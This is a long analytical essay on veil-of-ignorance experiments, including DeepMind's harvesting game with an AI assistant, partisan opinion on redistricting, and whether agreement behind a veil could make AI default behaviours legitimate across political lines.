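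Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drives the veil's effect, rather than politics or attitudes to risk. Participants were randomly assigned to choose with or without the veil, so both conditions had about the same mix of left and right, and a difference in politics could not have produced the average difference in choices. But people on the left and right might still respond differently to the veil, and comparing the averages would not show that.

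### Why mentions of fairness predict choice so well

In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. The figures for political orientation look much smaller, but the measures are too different to compare directly.

The researchers measured fairness by asking participants "Why did you choose this principle?" after the round. Two raters who did not know the participants' conditions marked whether each answer mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, so the measure is reliable. However, the explanation partly restates the choice, because a person who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged will describe that as fair, and one who has asked for as many trees as possible will talk about productivity.

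Suppose that three-quarters of the people who chose the prioritarian principle called it fair, and that only one in twenty of those who chose the maximising principle mentioned fairness. With 75% of people choosing the prioritarian principle, that difference alone would produce an R² of about 51%, even if everyone had chosen for some other reason and thought of fairness only when asked.

A general political scale is unlikely to predict one choice about trees as well as the person's own account of that choice. Fairness and politics could also both be part of the explanation. If people on the left choose the prioritarian principle more often because they care more about fairness to the worst-off, the effect of fairness in a model that uses only mentions of fairness will include some of the effect of politics.

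The evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness is better, because it comes from comparing the two conditions. The odds of mentioning fairness were 2.2 times as high behind the veil in study 1, 2.3 times in study 2, 1.7 times in study 3 and 2.4 times in study 5. In study 5, however, the veil had no significant effect on what people chose. Talk of fairness can therefore increase without a clear change in choices, which is a reason to doubt that one simply causes the other.

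Among people behind the veil, those who believed they were playing with humans (study 2) were more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choices than those who knew they were playing with bots (study 4; odds ratio 1.7). This suggests that the explanations reflect some real concern for others. Even with bots, mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8% of the variation in choices, while risk attitudes accounted for 8.9%.

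### Standing by a choice that no longer pays

The researchers also tested what they call reflective endorsement, whether people stand by a principle after learning their position, even when it no longer benefits them. After the round, each participant imagined playing again in a newly drawn field and chose a principle for that round. The important cases were people whose first choice had brought them the assistant's help but would not in the new field. For example, someone who had chosen the prioritarian principle and then worked a sparse field might now have a dense one.

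In studies 1, 2 and 3, people who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choice in this situation (odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3). Studies 4 and 5 showed no significant difference. Study 2 was large enough to analyze the two principles separately.

| First choice in study 2 | Repeated it, behind the veil | Repeated it, position known |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 66% | 30% |
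| Maximising | 29% | 33% |

The veil was associated with more stable choices only among people who had chosen the prioritarian principle. Participants behind the veil who mentioned fairness were also more likely to repeat their choice, but in study 1 this result is based on only 27 people.

Part of the difference between 66% and 30% probably comes from who ends up in each group. In the known-position condition, many people with sparse fields chose the prioritarian principle because it benefited them, and dropped it when it no longer did. Nobody behind the veil could choose it for that reason. Suppose 30% of all people would stand by the prioritarian principle in any field, everyone else follows their interest when they know it, and 75% choose the principle behind the veil. Then 30 of every 75 people who chose it there, or 40%, would repeat their choice even if the veil had changed nobody's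 convictions. The observed 66% is well above 40%, so the veil may have made some people more committed to the principle, though the effect is smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost no money by repeating their choice, and some may have done so just to seem consistent. In the real-time game, the researchers had to leave 421 people out of this analysis because their harvests did not match the rank of their fields, for example when a skilled player in a sparse field overtook someone in a denser one.

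Weidinger and colleagues add that political affiliation did not appear to have much effect on endorsement, but they give no figure in the article. In study 1, there were 27 people behind the veil whose choice no longer benefited them, so a comparison of left and right would have had about 13 people on each side.

The 421 exclusions also matter for the view that left and right disagree about facts. In the described versions of the game, a player's harvest depended entirely on luck. In the real-time version, it also depended on skill and effort, as in the mixed society where Mitchell's participants disagreed most. If left and right do disagree about facts, politics should have predicted choices better in study 3 than in studies 1 and 2. The existing data could show whether it did.

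### The people who took part and the options they had

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to live in the United Kingdom, speak fluent English and have completed at least 200 earlier studies with an approval rate of at least 95%. People with that much practice may be better than most at working out what a game is about. The analysis excluded about one in six participants because they failed the comprehension test.

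The researchers list no political quotas among their criteria. This affects R², which depends on how evenly the sample is split between liberals and conservatives as well as on how differently they choose. An 11-point gap gives an R² of about 2.5% when the two groups are equal in size, but only about 1.5% when there are four liberals for every conservative. A sample with few conservatives would therefore understate the importance of politics.

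The researchers were modest about how far the results extend. They called the work a proof of concept in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*. They told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and cultures and with other uses of AI.

Offering only two principles is a more serious problem for the political question, because groups given more options have mostly chosen a floor principle, as in Frohlich's 1987 experiment. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses as its human baseline an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer with 34 groups of students. Of these, 23 agreed to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, only one agreed to raise the lowest income as far as possible, and seven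 reached no agreement. Participants in the harvesting game who preferred a floor had to choose one of the two principles offered.

This can hide a political difference, as the invented figures below show.

| First preference | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 50% | 20% |
| Floor | 40% | 60% |
| Maximising | 10% | 20% |

The gap between left and right in support for the prioritarian principle is 30 points. If the floor is not available and three-quarters of its supporters on each side choose the prioritarian principle instead, 80% of the left and 65% of the right will choose it, and the gap will be 15 points. Both sides then appear to agree on a principle that only a fifth of the right prefers when the floor is available. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles like the floor, and rules such as giving everyone equal benefits.

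AI agents are a cheap way to test longer menus of principles, but a poor substitute for people. When Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor principle, a stronger consensus than the students had reached. In further tests, 14 of 33 groups that ran on Chinese language models chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of 33 that ran on American ones. A result that depends this much on the choice of model is weak evidence of how British voters on the left and right would choose.

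### Weak political links in two later studies

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems. They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom with quotas for age, sex and party, and measured politics with five questions on economic and social attitudes as well as voting intention. Participants imagined being policymakers choosing between two policies. One gave everyone the same quality of life, while the other made some people better off and others worse off. Participants would be affected too, but did not know whether they would gain or lose. The risk of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell step by step until they accepted it.

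When the choices did not involve a risk of death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and this aversion was not significantly related to their politics (r = −0.05, p = 0.44). The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to +0.07, so it includes a correlation of −0.13, which is about as strong as an 11-point gap in the harvesting game. Cooper and colleagues suggest that asking about life satisfaction instead of money may have made people's usual economic opinions less relevant to their answers.

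Participants also made similar choices about risks to themselves alone, and 73% were more averse to inequality in society than to personal risk. This supports the idea that people behind a veil are doing more than insuring themselves, and unlike DeepMind's measure of fairness, it does not rely on how people explain their choices afterwards. But like Norton and Ariely's survey, the study had no group that knew its position, so it cannot show whether the veil contributed to the weak political link.

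Politics can also be a weak predictor without any veil. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked American adults how an AI system should act in ten situations where two values conflict, such as safety and autonomy. In one, a user with little savings wants help writing an immediate resignation letter after a bad day at work. The researchers set a minimum number of participants for each of five political groups, from very progressive to very conservative, and analysed responses from 1,649 people.

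Political identity was not significantly related to which of five values a person put first (p = 0.32). Equity was the only value whose weight differed meaningfully with politics. Progressives gave it about a fifth more weight than very conservative participants did. The correlation was −0.106, which when squared gives about 1.1% of the variation in that weight. This is similar to the 1.0% and 2.5% in DeepMind's first study, although the two studies' statistics are calculated differently.

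Mitic and colleagues studied a different country and asked different questions, so their result does not show how large the gap was among DeepMind's participants who knew their positions. It does show that political orientation can be a weak predictor of what people want from AI even when nothing is hidden from them. Perhaps people have not yet connected most choices about AI with their politics. If so, the gap behind the veil could be small for reasons unrelated to the veil.

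### A test that would decide the matter

The necessary test compares the political gap in the two conditions within a single model. For a choice between two principles, a suitable model is

log odds of choosing the prioritarian principle = *a* + *b* × veil + *c* × right + *d* × (veil × right) + terms for position

Here "veil" is 1 for people behind the veil and 0 otherwise, and "right" is 1 for people on the right and 0 for those on the left. The coefficient *c* is the political gap when positions are known, and *c* + *d* is the gap behind the veil. If the right chooses the prioritarian principle less often, *c* is negative, and a positive *d* (up to the size of *c*) means the veil narrows the gap. The position terms record whether a person who knew her field stood to gain from the principle, and allow the effect of self-interest to differ between the two political sides. The researchers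 should also publish the share of each side that chose the principle in each condition, so that readers can compare the gaps in percentage points.

To show that left and right choose alike, the researchers need to decide in advance the largest gap they will count as negligible. Under equivalence testing, they can then claim a negligible gap only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that bound. With a bound of 10 points, the gap between 80% support on the left and 71% on the right could still count as negligible. A bound of 5 points would be more convincing but requires four times as many people.

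The sample sizes below assume equal numbers of participants on the left and right, a 50% prioritarian share when positions are known, and a 75% share behind the veil. Each sample size gives an 80% chance of success, and the first two rows assume that the true gap or change is zero.

| Aim | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the gap behind the veil is negligible | 640 people behind the veil | 2,570 people behind the veil |
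| Show that the veil changes the gap by a negligible amount | 3,000 people in all | 12,000 people in all |
| Detect a narrowing of this size | 2,750 people in all | 11,000 people in all |

By this standard, none of the published political figures shows that the gap is negligible. The interval for study 1 extends to 28 points, and it would still reach 20 points in a group of 390 with the same R².

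A new study should also recruit equal numbers from the left and right, include a floor principle, and ask about economic and cultural views separately. It should measure politics before the game, ideally some days earlier, because choosing a principle could influence how people later describe their politics. To test the view that left and right divide over facts, half the participants in each condition could play a version in which the reasons for poor harvests are unclear. Finding out whether the veil's effect on the political gap differs between the two versions would take several times as many people.

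The veil might narrow the political gap in real politics but not in a game that assigns fields by lottery. Another version of the game could therefore base each player's field on her actual income. If the veil narrows the gap in that version but not under the lottery, that would be good evidence that income differences cause part of the political divide.

Existing data could give a first answer, because Weidinger and colleagues asked about politics in both conditions and have put their anonymised data and analysis scripts online. If the 2,101 people in their analyses were evenly split between left and right and between the two conditions, pooling all five studies would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of roughly 9 to 11 points in the gap between left and right. The exact figure depends on how closely people who knew their field followed their own interest. Many participants probably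 placed themselves near the centre, which would make the test less sensitive, but it could still reveal a large narrowing or widening of the gap.

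## Whether agreement lasts once people know which party gains

In the harvesting game, many people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil stood by it when a new field made it unprofitable for them. Party made no difference in the game, but it often does in disputes over real rules, where people may know which party a rule will help even when they can't tell how it will affect them personally. For example, a voter may not know where she will live in five years but still see that a new map of electoral districts favours the Democrats.

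A veil that hides only people's own positions still lets them see which party gains, and this knowledge affects agreement differently from knowledge of one's own position. Suppose that 70% of the left and 70% of the right favour a rule behind the veil, and that expecting to gain raises support by 20 points while expecting to lose lowers it by 20. If a lottery makes half of each side gain and half lose, support rises to 90% among those who gain and falls to 50% among those who lose, so each side still averages 70%. If the rule instead helps the left as a whole and hurts the right, and people care as much about their party's gains as about their own, support rises to 90% on the left and falls to 50% on the right, a 40-point gap that opens without anyone changing their view of what is fair.

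### Reforms that both parties had called unfair

The political scientists Daniel Biggers and Shaun Bowler tested this with two panel studies of American partisans. They first asked people how fair ten changes to election rules would be. A week later they asked the same people whether they supported some of those changes, and varied which party stood to gain. The first study began in March 2017 with 561 Republicans and 1,096 Democrats, and the second in spring 2018 with 929 Republicans and 937 Democrats. Between 70% and 79% of participants returned for the second survey.

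Democrats and Republicans disagreed about many of the changes. Democrats were more likely to call photo identification unfair, for instance, and Republicans objected more to automatic registration. But both ranked the same three proposals among the four least fair: a civics test for voters, a poll tax, and making it easier for officials to discard wrongly marked ballots even when the voter's intention is clear. In the second survey, some participants read that such a reform would affect "voters" in general, while others read that it would affect voters who tend to support one named party, either the Republicans or the Democrats.

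Participants answered on a four-point scale from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. In 2017, Democrats were about a fifth of a point less opposed to the civics test, discarding ballots and removing inactive voters from the rolls when the people affected were Republicans instead of Democrats. Republicans were a third to a half of a point less opposed to the same reforms when the people affected were Democrats, and their average on removing inactive voters moved from mild opposition to mild support. The poll tax was the only reform Democrats opposed equally whichever party it affected, but Republicans opposed it slightly less when it affected Democrats.

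Party interest weakened objections even among people who had personally rated a reform as unfair. In 2017, Democrats in this group shifted toward support by 0.12 to 0.14 points on three of the four reforms, and Republicans shifted on all four. In 2018, the shift was statistically significant for Democrats on one reform and for Republicans on three, using one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The group's average did not move from opposition to support in either year.

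These figures compare reforms that help a person's party with reforms that hurt it, so they combine two reactions. Compared with the neutral wording, Democrats mainly viewed reforms that helped their party more favourably, while Republicans mainly viewed reforms that hurt theirs less favourably. Some Republicans may simply have decided that a reform was even less fair than they had thought. The neutral wording was also a poor veil of ignorance. In a separate survey, among Democrats who expected a reform to affect the parties differently, between 55% and 70% expected it to hurt their own.

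### Fair maps and party maps

Most American states redraw their congressional districts every ten years, after the census. Where the state legislature draws the lines, the majority party can gerrymander them to win more seats than its votes would otherwise bring. Some states use an independent commission instead. Researchers can therefore ask people to choose between a fair procedure and an advantage for their own party, but two who did so reached nearly opposite conclusions.

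McCarthy (2019), in *The Limits of Partisanship in Citizen Preferences on Redistricting*, argues that most citizens choose fairness when the choice is explicit. In the first experiment, Democrats saw four maps of Maryland and Republicans saw four maps of North Carolina. The maps were the current one, already gerrymandered for the respondent's party; a more extreme version of it; a gerrymander for the opposing party; and a map of the kind a nonpartisan commission might draw. About 65% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats chose the nonpartisan map. Roughly 20% chose the more extreme map for their own party and 10% chose the current one.

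A control group saw the same choice in a fictional state called Americana, where the "American Party" competed with the "National Party". This works rather like a veil over party advantage, since nobody belongs to either party. McCarthy found that people who saw the real party names were slightly less likely to choose a fair map, and that the difference came mainly from those for whom party is an important part of their identity.

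His second experiment dropped the maps and gave 2,184 respondents a direct choice. Democrats chose between a commission in Maryland, which would probably give their party five seats and the Republicans three, and a map that would give their party all eight. Republicans had a similar choice in Indiana, between a six-to-three split and all nine seats. Among Democrats, 74% chose the commission, as did 78% of Republicans. Telling Democrats that Republicans in Indiana would "not hold back" from an extreme gerrymander lowered their support for the commission by six points, while the equivalent message had no clear effect on Republicans. An offer from the other side to end gerrymandering together did not raise support in either party.

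In *Party Over Principles*, McLaughlin (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people about their own state's legislature. They read that a nonpartisan organisation had proposed a new district map that reflected the state's voters more accurately than the current one. Among those told nothing else, 51% chose the new map. Support fell to 22% among people also told that their party would probably lose seats, 21% among those told that their own district would become less likely to elect someone from their party, and 18% among those told both. The online appendix gives 95% intervals of 45% to 56% for people told nothing else and 18% to 27% for those told only that their party would probably lose seats, so the fall between these groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

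In a second experiment with about 1,000 people, McLaughlin added a map that critics called unfair but that would help the respondent's party, and only 34% wanted it.

| Experiment | Fairer option | Alternative | Chose the fairer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Democrats | Commission, 5–3 for own party | Own party wins all 8 seats | 74% |
| McCarthy, Republicans | Commission, 6–3 for own party | Own party wins all 9 seats | 78% |
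| McLaughlin 1, no party effect stated | New map | Current map | 51% |
| McLaughlin 1, own party loses seats | New map | Current map | 22% |
| McLaughlin 2, own party loses seats | New map | Current map | 39% |
| McLaughlin 2, own party could gain | Current map | New, unfair map | 66% |

*Is Gerrymandering Poisoning the Well of Democracy?* (Williamson and Justwan, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that party interest has a considerable influence but that people's sense of fairness moderates it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why one experiment found 78% and another 22%.

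The two researchers asked respondents to make very different sacrifices for fairness. McCarthy's respondents could choose the commission and still see their party win most of the seats, while the alternative would leave their opponents with none. McLaughlin's respondents had to accept a loss of unknown size, and their alternative was merely to keep the current map, which nobody had described as a gerrymander. They were also deciding about their own state, whereas most of McCarthy's national sample presumably did not live in or near Maryland or Indiana.

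Nearly half of McLaughlin's respondents preferred to keep the existing map even when they weren't told that changing it would hurt their party. This preference can't explain why support fell by 29 points once they were told it would, because the current map was an option in every group. It could explain why people were readier to protect an advantage than to seize one, since refusing the unfair map also meant leaving things as they were. McLaughlin accepts that his design cannot separate a special dislike of losses from a preference for the status quo. McCarthy's first experiment suggests that the preference isn't universal, because few of his respondents wanted to keep a current map with long, snaking districts that favoured their own side.

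McLaughlin and McCarthy got similar answers when they asked similar questions about whether a respondent's party should take an unfair advantage it did not yet have. In McLaughlin's study 66% said no, as did about three-quarters in McCarthy's. The two researchers disagree about whether people will give up something their party already holds. McLaughlin's evidence on this is better, because he compared people who knew what their party would lose with people who did not. McCarthy found that 74% and 78% chose the commission when they knew the parties, but his second experiment had no version that hid the parties.

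### The redistricting disputes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map in the middle of the decade in order to gain five seats. California's Democrats answered with Proposition 50, a ballot measure that aimed to win five seats back. Californians had created an independent commission in 2008 and extended its powers to congressional districts in 2010. In November 2025 they suspended its congressional map until 2030 and put one drawn by the legislature in its place, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who draws legislative district lines, and how often do they change?*

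The vote roughly tested whether people would still endorse a principle when they knew which party would gain, though the electorate had changed in fifteen years. Newsday (2025) reported from a survey of more than 4,000 California voters that most disliked redrawing districts to favour Democrats. Supporters overwhelmingly told CBS News that opposing the Trump administration was one of their reasons. National opinion moved in a similar way. When Texas's plan was still a proposal, YouGov found that 76% of Americans considered gerrymandering unfair and only 24% would support it to counter Texas. After the plan passed, a majority of Democrats told YouGov that they would approve of a Democratic gerrymander in their own state in response.

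The best evidence on these disputes comes from an experiment in Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), a survey of 2,750 Americans that September. Respondents read about one party redrawing the districts of an unnamed state and the other party doing the same elsewhere in response. The researchers varied which party moved first and, for some respondents, named neither party. The table shows approval of the first move.

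| Party that moves first | Republicans who approve | Democrats who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 64% | 8% | 56 points |
| "One party" | 52% | 13% | 39 points |
| Democrats | 33% | 34% | −1 point |

Both sides applied a double standard of about the same size. Republicans were 31 points more likely to approve when their own party moved first, and Democrats were 26 points more likely. Republicans were also more accepting of redistricting in general, by about 28 points averaged across the two rows that name a party. These two differences add up to a 56-point gap when Republicans move first and cancel out when Democrats do. The near-perfect agreement in the last row is therefore a coincidence and not evidence of a shared principle.

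Leaving out the parties' names did not produce agreement either. Part of the 39-point gap may come from different values. But the Texas redistricting dispute was in the news in September 2025, so many people who read about "one party" starting a round of redistricting must have thought of Texas and known which party would gain.

Party interest may not be the only reason people abandon a rule they consider fair. In *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025) asked Americans about an unnamed governing party that redrew districts to win more seats. The share who called this at least somewhat justified was 24%, but it was 37% when respondents also read that the other party had done the same in an earlier term. Across the experiments, people who support no party were often the most responsive to such justifications. They had no party of their own to defend,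 so at least some of the effect comes from a belief that breaking a rule is more acceptable when the other side has already broken it.

Someone who believes her party may break democratic norms after the other party has done so should, to be consistent, grant her opponents the same right, but many partisans do not. Bright Line Watch asked about such retaliation by each party. Among Democrats, 73% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for their own party, but 64% thought it never acceptable for Republicans. Among Republicans, 52% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for their own party, but 67% thought it never acceptable for Democrats.

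Much of the public's agreement about gerrymandering may also depend on not knowing who benefits. Good Authority's *Americans hate gerrymandering — except when they don't* describes a 2026 YouGov poll in which large majorities of both parties opposed maps that favour one side, but 44% of people couldn't say whether their own state's districts were fair. An earlier survey by McLaughlin and others found that only 36% knew who drew their state's districts. In that survey, people whose own party had drawn the map were the most satisfied, ahead of those whose state used an independent commission. Still, support for retaliation has limits. *Public Opinion Toward Redistricting* (Hood and McKee, 2026) reports that, when asked about Texas and California, 51.9% of respondents wanted neither party to redraw districts mid-decade, and 18.3% thought one party should do so if the other did.

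### Hiding a partner's party and a partner's payoff

Researchers can hide party from people more successfully when the choice is about money and the other person is a stranger. For *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) recruited 1,698 American partisans in the two days before the polls closed in the 2022 midterm elections. Each chose between option A, which paid the chooser $1.80 and a partner $0.30, and option B, which paid each of them $1.50. Some knew their partner supported the same party, some knew their partner supported the opposing party, and others knew nothing about their partner's politics.

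In a second version, participants knew their own payoffs but not their partner's. One option gave the partner $0.30 and the other gave $1.50, with either arrangement equally likely, and participants could click once, for free, to see which was which. The table shows the share who chose $1.80 for themselves, counting only cases where that choice left the partner with $0.30.

| Partner | Partner's payoff shown | Partner's payoff hidden at first |
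|---|---|---|
| Same party | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| Party unknown | 27.9% | 49.5% |
| Opposing party | 40.2% | 61.2% |

With all payoffs shown, people were twice as likely to be selfish towards an opponent as towards someone from their own party. Hiding the partner's party made this favouritism impossible but did not much change how generous people were overall. When the party was hidden, 27.9% were selfish, close to the 29.9% average of the other two groups. People treated partners from their own party somewhat worse than when they knew the party, and opponents somewhat better.

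When the partner's payoff was hidden, about two-thirds of participants never clicked to reveal it, whatever the partner's party. If a participant doesn't look, the partner can expect 90 cents on average from either option, so taking the extra 30 cents seems to do no harm. The selfish act is choosing not to look, and economists call this kind of excuse "moral wiggle room".

The excuse roughly halved the gap between how people treated opponents and how they treated fellow partisans, from 20.7 points to 9.6, and the odds ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.5. But the gap shrank because people became more selfish towards everyone, most of all members of their own party, so the smaller gap does not mean that they treated opponents better. The narrowing is also uncertain. In the regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, the gap narrows by 12.9 points, with a standard error of 6.9.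 Robbett and colleagues find stronger evidence of narrowing when they count everyone who declined to look as having used the excuse.

They report that Republicans account for the narrowing. Hiding the payoff made Republicans nearly 40 points more selfish towards other Republicans but only about 12 points more selfish towards Democrats, while Democrats became about 27 points more selfish towards members of both parties. But the contrast between the two parties has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

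This sort of ignorance is almost the reverse of a veil, which hides the chooser's own payoff. Robbett's participants knew what they would receive and could avoid learning what their choice cost someone else. They could also end their ignorance at any moment, which a veil does not allow, but mostly chose not to. Hiding the partner's party is more like a veil because it withholds information that people would use to discriminate, as a screen does at an orchestra audition. But choosers still knew their own payoffs, and more than a quarter of participants took the larger sum at a stranger's expense.

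### Testing endorsement when a party stands to lose

The harvesting game tested reflective endorsement only under a change of position. Bol and colleagues' voting experiment likewise assigned positions by lottery, and these had no link to participants' real parties. Studies of redistricting suggest that party advantage could be a harder test, but they covered electoral rules, and none began with a choice of allocation principle behind a veil.

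A version of the harvesting game could combine the two. Suppose each group has ten players, five Democrats and five Republicans, and five of the ten fields are sparse. A lottery can give four of the sparse fields to one party and one to the other. The prioritarian principle helps the party with four sparse fields, and the chooser's own field can be sparse or not.

| | Chooser has a sparse field | Chooser has a dense field |
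|---|---|---|
| Four sparse fields go to her party | She and her party gain | Her party gains but she does not |
| Four sparse fields go to the other party | She gains but the other party gains more | Only the other side and one of her own party gain |

The informative cells are the two where personal and party interest conflict. If people with dense fields keep the prioritarian principle when it helps their own party but drop it when it helps their opponents, their endorsement depends on which party gains. The second choice should determine how much real money the players receive, which it did not do in the DeepMind studies.

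Half of the participants would first choose a principle behind the veil. A week later, everyone would learn the distribution of fields and make a binding choice. The researchers would compare how much party advantage sways the two groups. Counting everyone's final choice, including that of people who first preferred the maximising principle, would avoid the selection problem that complicates those studies' endorsement figures. If party advantage normally shifts support for the prioritarian principle by 30 percentage points, about 2,900 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting that the earlier choice had reduced the shift to 20.

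Two additions would connect the game to the disputes over maps. Some groups could start with an assistant that already follows the principle favouring one party, so that changing it means giving up an advantage, as in McLaughlin's first experiment. Others could learn that a chooser from the opposing party had picked whichever principle paid her own side in an earlier round. People who abandon the prioritarian principle only after learning this are responding to their opponents' conduct, and a promise that both parties must keep might persuade them to choose it again. Such a promise would do little to persuade people who abandon the principle as soon as it costs their party money.

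## Whether agreement behind the veil could make AI defaults legitimate across political lines

An AI default is how a system behaves when neither its user nor its operator has asked for something else. If most Democrats and Republicans kept to the principle they had chosen behind the veil, even in a game where it cost their party money, a developer could build that principle into a default. But the players' agreement on a rule for sharing help would not show that anyone else ought to accept the default. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, which they think can inform a moral debate but can't settle it.

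### From agreement to legitimacy

A default is legitimate here if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred a different one. One could argue that agreement behind the veil gives them such a reason.

1. People of opposed politics choose the same principle behind the veil.
2. The veil is a fair way to choose.
3. If people choose a principle fairly and stand by it after learning their positions, it has a claim on all of them.
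4. An AI default built on that principle is therefore legitimate across political lines.

Much of this comes from Iason Gabriel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, he wanted to keep some people from imposing their values on others. He argued that even a designer who had discovered the true morality could not convince everyone of it with evidence and reason, so building it into powerful AI could mean dominating those who disagreed. He thought developers should instead look for a fair way to choose principles, and the veil is one of three ways he considered. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) added Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds of the institutions that shape their lives. He applied it to AI systems that help decide who gets bail, welfare or a loan.

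Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind write that the veil "may be a mechanism to reach agreement" between people with different political beliefs, but they do not conclude that such agreement would make AI defaults legitimate. In Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel added that experiments like theirs cannot determine the principles for AI on their own, because "democratically legitimate avenues are required for that". The PsyPost article went further and suggested that the veil can transcend political biases.

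### The people who chose differently

In Rawls's original position the choice is unanimous, so a Rawlsian can tell anyone who later complains that they would have chosen the same principle behind the veil. In an experiment, some participants choose differently. If 81% of liberals and 69% of conservatives chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, then out of a thousand people on each side, 190 liberals and 310 conservatives chose the maximising principle. These percentages would fit the figures from the harvesting game. The 500 people disagreed without knowing their position, so nobody can tell them that they would have agreed behind the veil. Conservatives make up 62% of them, so their complaint could look partisan even though most people on both sides chose the same principle.

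If three-quarters of participants choose the prioritarian principle and two-thirds of those choose it again when it leaves them worse off, as in DeepMind's second study, only about half of all participants choose it both times.

A defender can reply that majorities decide many things legitimately. Gabriel's 2020 article supports this on the grounds that majority voting lets more people live under rules they have endorsed and counts everyone equally. But then the vote makes the principle legitimate, and the defender has to explain what the veil adds. Without the veil, if 60 voters in every 100 have dense fields and everyone votes for whatever benefits them, the maximising principle wins every time and the 40 with sparse fields never get any help. Behind the veil, the same voters have to consider that they might be among the 40. The veil therefore protects people whose position puts them in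 the minority, but not people who are there because of their convictions.

### What people would have accepted and what they did accept

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Someone who learns that her field is dense could make the same objection to a principle she would have chosen behind the veil.

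Participants in the harvesting game chose a principle, but only for a game about trees. For everyone else the agreement is hypothetical, both because they did not take part and because the game was not about the AI system they now use. Users who click "I accept" on a chatbot's terms of service give actual consent, but hardly any of them are thinking about a principle of distribution.

Rawls answers that the original position is persuasive because it rests on conditions we already accept. Most people agree, for example, that being born rich is no reason to get favourable tax laws, and the veil helps them work out what follows. On this view, the owner of the dense field should accept the principle for the reasons behind it, not because she made a promise.

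That answer defends the principle, but it may not show that anyone has the right to impose it. A mechanic may do excellent work at a fair price, yet he can't repair a stranger's car without asking and then send her the bill. Gabriel's 2020 article draws a similar distinction, following the philosopher A. John Simmons. Voting and public discussion can show both that a principle is justified and that people have actively endorsed it, and this endorsement makes it binding in a way it would not otherwise be. Gabriel thinks less powerful forms of AI may not need such endorsement, but systems making decisions on a national or international scale may need it.

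Hypothetical agreement can still be useful in practice. An assistant with ten hours of help to give must allocate them somehow, and it will often start work before anyone has voted on how. Until then, the likely alternative to a principle chosen behind a veil is whatever the developer prefers. This supports using the veil to choose a provisional default that people can later confirm or replace. Weidinger and Gabriel propose something close to this when they call helping the worst-off "a good starting point".

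### A fair procedure and an acceptable result

People may accept a default because they accept how it was chosen, or because they like what it does. A voter can accept an election and still dislike the winner, and a user may be happy with a default that three executives picked in private. The experiments mainly provide evidence about whether people like what a default does. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants which principle they wanted, but not whether they would accept one that a stranger had chosen behind a veil.

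Left and right could also disagree about whether the procedure is fair. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that people disagree about how to settle moral questions as well as about the questions themselves. In a veil experiment, somebody has to decide what to hide, which principles to offer and how to describe them. A participant who favours an income floor could reasonably object to being offered only the prioritarian and maximising principles, even if she chose between them without knowing her position. Organisers could answer this objection by letting people from both parties propose the principles.

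In 2020 Gabriel was looking for a fair process and predicted its result only tentatively, whereas in 2022 he starts from Rawls's principles and applies them to AI. He argues that a system that has become part of a major institution must make the worst-off as well off as it can, compared with alternative designs, or it risks being part of a practice that is "not fully legitimate". If this standard, which he calls strongly egalitarian, is correct, the maximising principle would not become legitimate for such a system even if a large bipartisan majority chose it behind a veil. A conservative could accept the 2020 argument and still object that the 2022 standard settles in advance what the procedure was supposed to decide.

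### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls described another way for people with opposed convictions to share principles, which he called an overlapping consensus. Each side knows its own convictions and endorses the same principle for its own reasons. Suppose a city guarantees every resident a minimum amount of help from its AI assistant. A socialist may support this because it makes people more equal, a Catholic because of a duty to the poor, and a believer in free markets because people need basic help before they can support themselves. Gabriel (2020) gives the example of human rights, which some people defend because they think life is sacred and others because such rights promote welfare.

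Agreement behind a veil may disappear once people learn who they are, whereas people in an overlapping consensus already know. An overlapping consensus also differs from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough. Some of the agreement about fair electoral maps in the United States may have been such a truce. Gabriel counts agreement on AI principles as an overlapping consensus only if people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

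The weakness of this approach is that people may agree on the wording of a principle but not on its meaning. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents by Anna Jobin and others. It found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. "Fairness" might require only that a system treat people without bias, or it might also concern who ends up better off. A veil experiment avoids this problem by making people choose between specific rules.

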